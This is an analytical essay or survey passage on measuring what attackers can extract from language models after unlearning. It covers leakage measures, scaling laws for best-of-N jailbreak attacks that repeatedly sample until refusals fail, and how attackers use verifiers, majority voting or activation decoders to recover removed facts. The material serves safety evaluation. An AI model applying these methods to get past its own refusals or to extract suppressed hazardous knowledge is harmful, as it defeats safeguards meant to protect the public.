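Measuring how much an attacker learns requires knowing what the attacker already knew, and developers rarely know this. Privacy researchers faced the same problem with statistical databases. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet a natural version of this standard. In their example, someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals the average, that person learns Gross's exact height, even if Gross's record isn't in the database.

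An attacker who already has related information may likewise be able to combine it with one harmless answer from the model to work out a removed fact. No developer can account for everything attackers might already know, so anyone who makes a claim about what attackers learn has to specify which attackers it covers.

Maximal leakage avoids part of the difficulty because it depends on which secrets the attacker considers possible, not on how likely they think each one is. This makes it a conservative measure but also a rather coarse one, since it is the same for an attacker who is 99% sure the secret is 669 as for one who has no idea.

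Researchers can also measure the starting point directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The internet-only group's performance is the baseline, so the researchers don't need to model anyone's beliefs. A developer could compare an original and an unlearned model in the same way, but such a trial takes months and measures how the average novice performs, which may poorly predict what the most capable attacker could do.

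### Estimating leakage from free text

These measures are easiest to calculate when there are few possible answers. On WMDP, Glukhov and colleagues used a language model as the attacker and recorded the probabilities it gave to each question's four options before and after the exchange. This gives an exact score, but only for that attacker and that question.

Maximal leakage is much harder to estimate for free text. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of 20 tokens. A tester can first sort replies into a few categories, for example by which bus number they contain, but this can only lower the estimate, because it discards any hints in the wording.

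Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information instead, and work out the fewest questions an attacker would need. If a secret has K equally likely values, each reply leaks I bits and the attacker wants to be right with probability q, the number of questions is at least

(q × log₂ K − 1) / I.

The minimum is 887 questions for one bus number in a thousand, a leak of 0.01 bits per reply and 99% certainty. They also give a simpler minimum, log₂(1/(1 − q)) / I, which they apply to every kind of secret. This formula can't be right in general. If one reply fully reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, the attacker needs only that reply, but the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven for 99% certainty.

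Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I for real replies, including those from models that had unlearned pages of Wikibooks, by training another network to calculate lower bounds on it. A lower bound can show that a model leaks, but a claim of removal needs an upper bound on the leakage, which their method doesn't provide.

### When general science counts as a leak

If every fact that helps an attacker counts as a leak, a model that has to forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano may also have to forget how craters form. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) offers a narrower rule, which protects facts that are hard to guess even for someone who knows the population well and allows a system to disclose facts that such a person could predict.

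In one of their examples, an insurance company learns from a medical database how often smokers develop lung disease, and adjusts the premium of a man named Bob accordingly. They don't consider this a breach of Bob's privacy, because anyone who knew the general risks could have drawn the same conclusion without the database.

Their measure, pointwise maximal leakage, applies to each output instead of averaging over all of them. For the model that gives the right bus number once in a thousand replies and otherwise refuses, the average leakage is about 1 bit, but the revealing reply leaks 10 bits.

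If no output may leak more than 3 bits, the chance of guessing any secret can rise at most eightfold, for example from one in a million to eight in a million. This holds for an attacker whose beliefs match the true probabilities. For attackers with other beliefs, Saeidian and colleagues prove only that no output can make them completely certain of a secret that hard to guess.

The distinction works well for a phone number or a bus route, which nobody can deduce from how telephones or buses work. It helps less with hazardous knowledge, much of which consists of general facts about chemistry or biology that an expert could predict. A developer who wants to keep these facts from an attacker has to decide how much of the surrounding science to remove too, and this will most hurt people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

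## How fast the chance of a leak grows with more attempts

An attacker may draw far more answers from a model than a tester can. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured leakage for up to 128 attempts. After 128, LoUK, one of the methods they tested, had leaked on 60% of the TOFU questions. Whether leakage would reach 65% or 95% after ten thousand attempts depends on how the curve of leakage against attempts continues. This is easy to work out for a single question but harder for a whole benchmark, because some questions leak far more readily than others. Most of the research on this curve is about refusals, where an attacker keeps asking until a model answers a request it should decline.

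### One question and many

For one question with a fixed p, the chance that k independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ᵏ. Each additional draw multiplies this chance by 1 − p, so it falls exponentially. For the bus number, every thousand draws cut it to 37% of what it was.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one draw to the next. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Across five sessions with the same model and temperature, the success rate on each problem varied barely more than chance would explain.

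An average over many questions behaves differently. Suppose a test has 31 questions, of which sixteen leak on 10% of draws, eight on 1%, four on 0.1%, two on 0.01%, and one on 0.001%. The table shows the expected number of questions that have not leaked, and how much of that number comes from the question that leaks least often.

| Draws per question | Questions with no leak | Part due to the most resistant question |
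|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Up to a thousand attempts, each tenfold increase roughly halves the number of questions that have not leaked. A curve with this constant proportional effect is called a power law, and it falls much more slowly than an exponential. The easy questions leak early, and after that the average depends on the few that hardly ever leak.

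After k draws, most questions with p well above 1/k have leaked and most with p well below 1/k have not, so the unleaked share is close to the share with p below about 1/k. In this example, the number of questions with p below a given threshold roughly halves each time the threshold is divided by ten, until only one is left.

### Where the power law comes from

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain two earlier findings. Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at mathematical problems and found that the average success rate followed a power law. Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied best-of-N jailbreaking, which means trying repeatedly to get a model past its refusals, and found that success rose predictably with the number of attempts.

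These power laws describe the negative logarithm of the average success rate. When the success rate is high, this nearly equals the failure rate. For example, a 10% failure rate gives 0.105.

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data for 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for independent draws predicts, but the average across them followed a power law.

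They proved that the average depends on how many questions have a p close to zero. Let f(p) be the density of questions at each value of p. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) over all values of p. For large k only small values of p matter, and there (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) is roughly C × p^(b−1) near zero, the integral comes to

average failure ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

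where C and b are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A smaller b means that more of the questions are crowded near zero, so the average falls more slowly. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of the failures. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law can't arise without such a tail of resistant questions.

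Meta's Llama 3 8B model had no such tail. Attackers got past its refusals on every request within the number of attempts allowed, and their average success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed a case where p has a minimum above zero. The failure rate in that case eventually falls exponentially, because even the hardest question has at least that minimum chance of success on each attempt.

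It is less clear why so many sets of questions have the right kind of tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include questions of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to publish a striking pattern than an untidy one. If so, the power law may reflect the questions as much as the models.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a method of prediction. They assume that p varies from question to question according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). The expected share of questions with at least one success in k attempts is

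1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)],

which for large k is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

α controls how fast success grows once k is large. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the remaining failures by 10^(−α), which is 0.4 if α is 0.4 and 0.1 if α is 1. A small α therefore means slow growth, because many questions have a p near zero. Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage, but their formula is clear.

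The fitting method was tested on simulated data with α = 0.4 and β = 4, where a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. The formula gives a success rate of about 74% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. If every question had exactly a 9% chance of success per attempt, the success rate would be above 99.9% after 100 attempts.

Under this distribution, about 30% of questions have a p below 1%, and about 12% have a p below 0.1%. Because of these resistant questions, an attacker would need roughly 6,600 attempts per question to succeed on 95% of all questions, compared with 32 if every question had the same p.

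For a given average p, variation in p between questions always slows the growth. In an extreme case, half the questions leak on 18% of draws and the other half never leak. The average is still 9%, but the share of questions that leak cannot exceed 50%.

Unlearning results show the same effect. With NPO, one sampled answer to a TOFU question leaked 20.6% of the time on average. If every question had leaked at that rate, 84% would have leaked within 8 attempts and 97.5% within 16, but Reisizadeh and colleagues measured 47.6% and 55.8%. Putting the average leak rate into the formula for a single question therefore greatly overestimates how much of the benchmark leaks.

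### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A tester can also err in the other direction, by estimating p separately for each question and applying the formula to each estimate. If a question produces no leak in 100 draws, its estimate is zero, and the tester predicts that it will never leak. Some of these questions will have a true p of one in 500, and most of those will leak within a thousand attempts.

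Feng and colleagues used this approach as the baseline for their main test. They tested 159 harmful requests in twelve cases, one for each combination of three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic judges. In each case, they used 100 samples per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The baseline's predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and their own method's by 1.66.

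In one case, the true success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was 92.6%. The baseline predicted 77.2% and the Beta model predicted 89.4%. The Beta model's largest error across the twelve cases was about six points, also an underestimate.

The version that did best used the Beta distribution only to estimate α, which makes its predictions less sensitive to whether p follows a Beta distribution. It predicted the failure rate after k attempts by multiplying the measured failure rate after n attempts by (n/k)^α. In the simulated example, the failure rate after 100 attempts is 26.4%. Multiplying this by (100/1,000)^α, which is about 0.4, gives a predicted failure rate of 10.5% after 1,000 attempts, or a success rate of 89.5%.

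Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with their own Beta model. They compared predictions with results from 10,000 real samples per question for harmful requests, mathematical problems and programming tasks. Their model was the most accurate. Fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic scales did especially badly, and often predicted success rates above 100%. One reason is that a power law may hold only at large k, while the tester has data only for small k.

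Both models assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes attackers who learn from each reply and adapt the next attempt. Such an attacker may need far fewer attempts than either model predicts.

The fitted α also depends on the test. Feng and colleagues warn that it may change with different questions, and it differs between attacks on the same model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. As with LoUK and BLUR-NPO on TOFU, a ranking at one number of attempts may not hold at another, so the tester also needs to know how fast each curve grows.

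Feng and colleagues describe an extension of the basic model in which a share π of the questions can never succeed. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π, whereas in the basic model every question has some chance of success, so the rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. The extension could matter more for unlearning than for refusals. If a developer had really removed 30% of the facts, and the decoding settings ruled out lucky guesses, leakage would level off at 70% however long the attacker continued. But a test of 100 draws can't reliably distinguish a question that never leaks from one that leaks once in a million draws, so the data may not be enough to tell which model applies.

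### Does the curve turn exponential?

Researchers disagree about what happens at larger budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law when the attack was weak or absent. Under stronger attacks, failure on some models fell faster. They describe both cases with one formula:

failure after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The constant ν plays the same role as α in the Beta model, while μ depends on the most resistant prompts. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of an unsafe reply, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

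For example, a minimum chance of 0.1% gives a μ of about 0.001. The exponential factor then reduces failures by about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. After 10,000 attempts it reduces them by a factor of about 22,000.

In their account, whether the curve changes shape therefore depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, the curve for Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to one. In their simplified mathematical model of text generation, no prompt remains almost perfectly safe under a strong enough attack.

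Biroli replied in *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026) that the switch to exponential growth may be an effect of small datasets. Any finite set of prompts has a hardest one. Once attackers have got past all the others, the average failure rate is that prompt's failure rate divided by the number of prompts, and a single prompt's failure rate falls exponentially with more attempts. The invented test with 31 questions has such a switch. Between 100,000 and a million draws, the expected number of unleaked questions falls by a factor of about 8,000, although the model has not changed.

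Biroli checked this explanation with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 attempts at each. The curve became exponential sooner for smaller random subsets of the requests and later for larger ones. If a minimum chance of failure shared by all requests caused this switch, adding requests should not keep postponing it.

The point at which the curve turned also depended heavily on which judge scored the replies. For one small Qwen model, the hardest request began to dominate the curve at around 100 attempts with a lenient automatic judge. With a stricter judge, this had not happened by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model predicted it at about 20,000. In a blind check of the Qwen model's replies, a human agreed with 14% of the lenient judge's verdicts of harm and 79% of the stricter judge's.

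Biroli also disputes the power law itself, proposing that the logarithm of p follows roughly a bell curve across prompts. Extremely resistant prompts would then be rarer than in a Beta distribution, so growth would gradually speed up. A power law has a constant exponent, but in the data the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling.

When Biroli fitted the models to the first 100 attempts and predicted the results up to 10,000, this version was more accurate than the Beta model. On two Qwen models, its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta model.

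These errors are small in percentage points. On the smaller Qwen model, the two versions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in a thousand was still unbroken. Either version will often be good enough for predicting results at a thousand attempts. The choice matters more when predicting results at many more attempts, or when many questions are highly resistant.

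Biroli's explanation for the exponential switch seems more likely, because any finite test must eventually produce one and the experiment with subsets supports it. It could also explain why stronger attacks make the switch visible, since they raise the hardest prompt's p and so bring the turning point into the measured range. But Biroli tested different attacks from Halder and colleagues, on a few open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and a strong enough attack could still give every prompt a real minimum chance of failure. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiments with many more prompts would help settle which explanation is right.

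### The growth rate γ

For unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise each method's curve by two numbers. One is L₁, the leakage on a single attempt. The other is a growth rate, γ, which they estimate by fitting

leakage after k attempts = 1 − (1 − L₁) × k^(−γ).

This has the same form as the power law for refusals, with γ in place of α. If γ is zero, extra attempts reveal nothing new. For NPO on TOFU, γ is 0.223, so under the fitted curve, 14% of the questions that have not yet leaked will leak each time the number of attempts doubles.

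The table gives γ on TOFU with temperature and top-p at 1.0. The last two columns, calculated from the published leakage figures, show the share of previously unleaked questions that leaked when the number of attempts doubled.

| Model | γ | New leaks, from 1 to 2 attempts | New leaks, from 64 to 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.359 | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| GradDiff | 0.293 | 14.3% | 22.9% |
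| NPO+ENT | 0.229 | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| NPO | 0.223 | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.155 | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| LoUK | 0.141 | 3.4% | 23.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.135 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| PMC | 0.027 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| RULE | 0.006 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Growth speeds up in every row, whereas the last two columns would be equal if leakage followed the fitted curve exactly. This doesn't settle the dispute between Biroli and the supporters of a power law, because the Beta model also predicts slow growth at first. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the share rises from 7% at the first doubling to 23% at the doubling from 64 to 128 attempts.

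γ can underestimate later growth because it averages the slow start with the faster growth that follows. For example, data that followed the Beta model with α = 0.4 and β = 4 would give a γ of only about 0.24 over 1 to 128 attempts.

The problem is worst for LoUK. Its fitted curve gives 29% leakage at 8 attempts and 52% at 128, but the measured figures were 20% and 60%. Extending the curve to 1,000 attempts gives 64%, but leakage would reach about 82% if it kept growing as fast as it did between 64 and 128 attempts. Both figures are extrapolations, but the gap between them shows that it would be risky to compare LoUK with other methods by γ alone.

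A model can also have a low γ and still leak many answers. If it always leaks half of the answers and never leaks the rest, its γ is zero, because extra attempts make no difference. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore require both L₁ and γ to be small.

The retrained model never saw the invented authors, yet its γ of 0.155 is higher than BLUR-NPO's, because more attempts also produce more lucky guesses. A rising curve is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if it rises faster, or starts higher, than the curve for a model that never had the knowledge.

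γ depends on the questions as well as on the method. For NPO it was 0.223 on TOFU and 0.48 on the MUSE news articles. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the TOFU score is a yes-or-no judgement and the MUSE score measures word overlap, but they give little reason to expect the same growth rate on a new set of facts.

### What carries over from refusals to removed knowledge

If each draw has a fixed chance of producing a certain kind of answer, the same mathematics applies whether that answer is a harmful instruction or a bus number. Averaged over many questions, the chance of getting such an answer at least once will grow more slowly than the formula for a single question suggests. When the number of draws is large, this average will depend mainly on the questions least likely to produce such an answer on any one draw.

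The mechanism may also be similar, because many unlearning methods seem to suppress knowledge that the model keeps, as refusal training does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the leak@k researchers, looked for such knowledge by training small decoders to turn a model's internal activations into text. It tested the decoders on questions left out of their training.

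One question from the MUSE news articles was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer to be forgotten was 2005. Three models, each unlearned by a different method, gave 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders attached to a layer near the end of each model all produced 2005. The researchers recovered substantial information in the same way on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, which matters because a single year could be a lucky guess.

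They also proved that a model's activations can contain a fact even when its outputs reveal nothing about it. The last step in producing a token converts the activations into scores, and those scores may not depend on the part of the activations that holds the fact. No number of attempts would then reveal it, and γ would be zero. A flat curve is therefore evidence that sampling from those prompts won't extract the fact, which is what matters for someone who can only ask questions, but it isn't evidence that the fact has gone from the weights.

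The numbers from research on refusals do not apply here, because each attempt in a best-of-N attack also varied the prompt, while Reisizadeh and colleagues used the same wording for every answer they sampled. Rewording the question may give a much higher p, so γ measured on one wording may be too low for an attacker who tries several.

Leaks of a removed fact may be rarer than harmful replies to a refused request, because only the right answer counts as a leak, while a refused request usually has many possible harmful replies. A short answer can still come up by luck. A model that refuses usually still has the knowledge, so it is reasonable to expect that enough attempts will get past the refusal. If unlearning has really removed a long passage, the curve of leak probability will look flat over any number of attempts an attacker could realistically make.

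An attacker can also usually see whether a model has refused or complied, but can't tell from a list of a thousand different bus numbers which one is right. An answer counted as a success in these statistics may therefore be of no use to the person who obtained it.

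## Whether the attacker can recognise the right answer

Getting the right answer and recognising it are separate problems for an attacker. Coverage is the chance that a right answer is among k outputs, and selection is the task of picking it out. *When More Sampling Hurts* defines the "identifiability gap" as the difference between how often a right answer appears and how often someone without an outside check can pick it.

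Leak@k measures coverage, which is whether the right answer appears among k samples. The tester can check this because they already know the answer. An attacker usually also has to work out which sample is right, unless they are willing to try them all, for example by emailing every address on a list.

Drawing more samples raises coverage without necessarily revealing which answer is right. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved this with an extreme example in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. A model picks evenly among many options, all but one of them good, and its behaviour doesn't depend on which one is bad. Nearly every sample is good, yet no number of samples would help someone identify the bad option. Likewise, if a model gives all thousand bus numbers equally often, no number of samples would help someone identify 669 as the right one.

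### What it costs to check an answer

How much this protects a secret depends on the attacker's verifier, meaning any test, tool or person that can tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacker can check a password by trying to log in. A card number is almost as easy to check, because the issuer calculates one digit from the others. Simple arithmetic therefore rules out most wrong numbers, and the payment system rejects the rest. For secrets like these, coverage is close to the real risk unless something limits the number of tries.

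An attacker can easily check a phone number by calling it and hearing who answers. Fifty calls might take an afternoon, but a million would take years. With that many candidates, the number of answers the attacker can check matters more than the number the model can produce.

An easy check can also make the model unnecessary. Anyone who waits at the bus stop can read the new number off the front of the bus. If checking takes no effort and there are only a thousand possible answers, the attacker can try them all. The model helps most when there are too many possible answers to try and its replies narrow them down.

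A long technical procedure is at the other extreme. Noticing a mistake in it may take years of training, and testing it may take equipment, materials and time. One wrong step can ruin the result, and the failure may not reveal which step was wrong. Someone with a hundred versions might be able to test only a few.

### Why an imperfect check sets a ceiling

Many checks catch some wrong answers and miss others. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are right, and that the attacker's check passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 right ones and 4,995 wrong ones pass, so only about 2% of the accepted answers are right. Sampling a million answers multiplies both counts by ten and leaves that share unchanged.

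Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that a sampled answer is right and passes the check, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the attacker draws k independent answers and picks at random among those that pass, then

P(the chosen answer is right) = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as k grows. The share of accepted answers that are right, a/s, doesn't depend on k, so the whole expression can't exceed it. In this example, a is 0.001 and s is about 0.051.

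| Draws | Chance that a right answer is among them | Chance that the attacker picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With a perfect check, the last two columns would be identical. The imperfect check does almost as well with ten draws, because often no wrong answer has passed it yet.

The ceiling makes a lower residual probability more valuable. If a developer cuts p from 0.1% to 0.01%, an attacker with a perfect check can compensate by drawing ten times as many answers. For an attacker with the 5% check, the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 0.2%, and drawing more answers cannot raise it. To be right half the time, the attacker would need a check that passed no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000.

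But even a poor check is useful as a first filter. At the original p of 0.1%, it leaves about 51 candidates for each right answer instead of 1,000, and an attacker may have time for a slower, more reliable check on 51. A second check that also passes 5% of wrong answers would raise the share of right answers to about 29% if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the same wrong answers passed both checks, the share would stay at 2%.

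### The ceiling in practice

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on computer programs. They used solutions to two programming benchmarks by models of varying ability, with at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which solutions were correct. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also truncated decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

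Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of these models, passing programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so unlimited resampling could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Wrongly rejecting a correct program would do less harm, because the model can produce another.

The share of false passes also grew with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks were solved early and the remaining ones were hard. In a simplified model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B, a solution is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong solutions pass the tests. By the formula above, about 96% of accepted solutions to easy tasks are right, compared with 37% for hard tasks.

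Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best policy for all four models they examined was to stop after at most five attempts. When it was high enough, the best policy was to make no attempts. When it was low, the best number of attempts could be much higher for some models.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker. If 2% of the answers an attacker accepts are right, acting on one is worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake is less than about a fiftieth of the gain from success. An attacker loses almost nothing by sending an unwanted email but may lose months on a failed technical procedure.

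The experiments covered only programming, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies wherever a check passes some wrong answers and the attacker has no other way to choose among the answers that pass.

### How much effort to spend on checking

Someone with a fixed amount of computing power must divide it between drawing answers and checking them. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right and how often the check is wrong, then picks the division with the highest predicted success. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on one or more of them. An attacker trying to recover removed knowledge would find SPLIT harder to use because it needs known right answers, which the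 attacker lacks.

More checking doesn't always help. In Iyengar's analysis of MATH-500, a set of maths problems, eight language models judged answers written by another model. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using a majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same increase in checking improved success by up to 4.8 points because the extra judgements filtered out more wrong answers.

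Iyengar also found that wrong answers from stronger models are harder to catch. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong. The two findings can both be true because GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, even though each one is more likely to pass the tests.

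The quality of an unlearned model's wrong answers therefore matters as well as the value of p. If the wrong answers are plausible bus numbers, 669 is hard to pick out, but if the model is damaged and all its other replies are gibberish, the one sensible reply is easy to spot.

### Majority voting

An attacker with no outside way to check answers can still use majority voting, which means drawing many answers and picking the most common one, even if it makes up less than half of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that the result settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give. Voting therefore recovers the right answer only if the model gives it more often than any single wrong one.

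An attacker who can't check answers can still find the right one by sampling many times and taking the most common answer, even if the right answer is rare. Suppose the right answer is 669, and a model gives it on 1% of draws and each of the other 999 numbers on about 0.1%. After 2,000 draws, 669 will have appeared about 20 times, and no other number is likely to have appeared even ten times.

Now suppose that, after unlearning, the model gives the wrong answer, 668, on 30% of draws and the right answer, 669, on 20%, with the rest scattered across other answers. One draw has a 20% chance of being right. With a hundred draws, 669 is almost certain to appear, but it has only about a 7% chance of being the most common answer. With a thousand draws, it has almost no chance, so an attacker who relies on the most common answer becomes more confident in the wrong number as they sample more.

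Some unlearning methods probably create this situation, because they train the model to prefer a substitute, such as the generic names that Eldan and Russinovich used for Harry Potter. The NPO model's wrong name for an invented author, Amos Golan, may be another example. If that name is the model's most common answer under ordinary sampling, voting will return it no matter how many replies the attacker draws.

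On mathematical problems, voting helps but falls well short of coverage. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyses 256 answers by a small Llama model to each of 500 problems. A right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but voting chose it for only 45%, and gained little after about 64 draws. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of voting's successes came from problems where the wrong answers were scattered.

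*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that the gains from voting levelled off by about 100 samples. The gains from choosing answers with a reward model, which scores them for quality, also levelled off.

Voting did worse in experiments that Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues reported in *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026). They asked five open models yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, and drew 25 answers from each model. None of five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. Weighting votes by the models' stated confidence didn't help, because the models were often confident when they were wrong.

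Asking several models didn't solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On 53% of the mathematical problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer. An attacker therefore can't treat agreement between models as proof that an answer is right.

Yes-or-no questions are in one respect the least favourable test of voting, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable. Such questions have only one possible wrong answer, so every wrong vote goes to it, and the right answer needs more than half the votes to win. When there are a thousand possible bus numbers, the wrong votes can be spread across many answers, and the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. The results may therefore understate how well voting can recover a removed name or number.

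### Recognising a fact the model rarely states

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts closer to those that unlearning targets. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who someone married or which company made a product, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. The table shows how often each way of choosing an answer gave the right one, averaged over the three models.

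| Way of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Classifier reading the model's activations | 23.7% |
| Perfect selection | 44.3% |

Picking the right answer whenever it appeared among the samples would have doubled the success rate, but voting barely improved on asking once. One question was about the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. One model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, so "Volvo" would appear about once in 80 draws and lose any vote over many draws.

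These models had not gone through unlearning, so the figures are only a rough guide to removed facts. Some of the right answers were probably also guesses that the model's training supported no better than its wrong answers.

The classifier in the table also revealed a different kind of leak. It is a simple program trained on questions with known answers to predict, using a model's activations, whether a proposed answer is right. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one.

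For those questions, sampling would suggest that the model didn't know the fact, even though it could in effect be used to verify it. Someone who had the weights and a list of candidate answers from elsewhere might not need the model to state the answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test whether unlearning removes this ability. The decoders that recovered information about Paul O'Grady's 2005 stag party from unlearned models give some reason to think that the ability often survives.

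### Whether checking will stay hard

Some knowledge is protected because answers are hard to verify. The number 669 looks no more correct than 668, so even a cleverer judge can't choose between them by reasoning alone. The attacker needs a source of information about the bus, and if none exists, a list of numbers may be of little use.

A judge can work through a program or a mathematical solution and find mistakes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested model judges on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of the problems in a single attempt, and at least one of eight attempts was right for 79.0%. Judges that compared the eight attempts, without seeing the tests that decided the score, chose a right one for 76.4%. They therefore achieved more than three quarters of the gain over a single attempt that perfect selection would have given.

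Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved that repetition can raise the accuracy of a judge that is only slightly better than chance. If a judge prefers the better of two answers 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent comparisons is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, and the judges on MATH-500 often made the same errors.

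More information can also improve a judge. In another experiment on the same software problems, judges recovered 24% of the possible gain without access to the surrounding code and 40% with it, although the candidate solutions were the same.

Checking a technical procedure is more like checking a program than a bus number, because its steps have to fit together and agree with established science. An expert or a capable model may therefore be able to reject some wrong versions without trying them. Results on software don't show how well this would work in a laboratory science, where no one can run a quick test, but they make it risky to assume that an attacker needs a laboratory to narrow down the list.

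The developer also can't control which verifier an attacker uses. An attacker can sample answers from an unlearned model and check them with a newer, stronger model, or save them until a better tool exists. As these tools improve, the unlearned model's wrong answers become easier to detect, because they are no more convincing than they were at release.

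## Whether very small probabilities can be measured before release

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model for the new bus number 1,024 times and never gets 669. This doesn't show that the residual probability, p, is zero, because a model with a p of one in a thousand would pass the same test about 36% of the time. The result only puts an upper limit on p, and that limit may be too high to rule out someone extracting the number with a script that asks repeatedly.

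### What a clean test rules out

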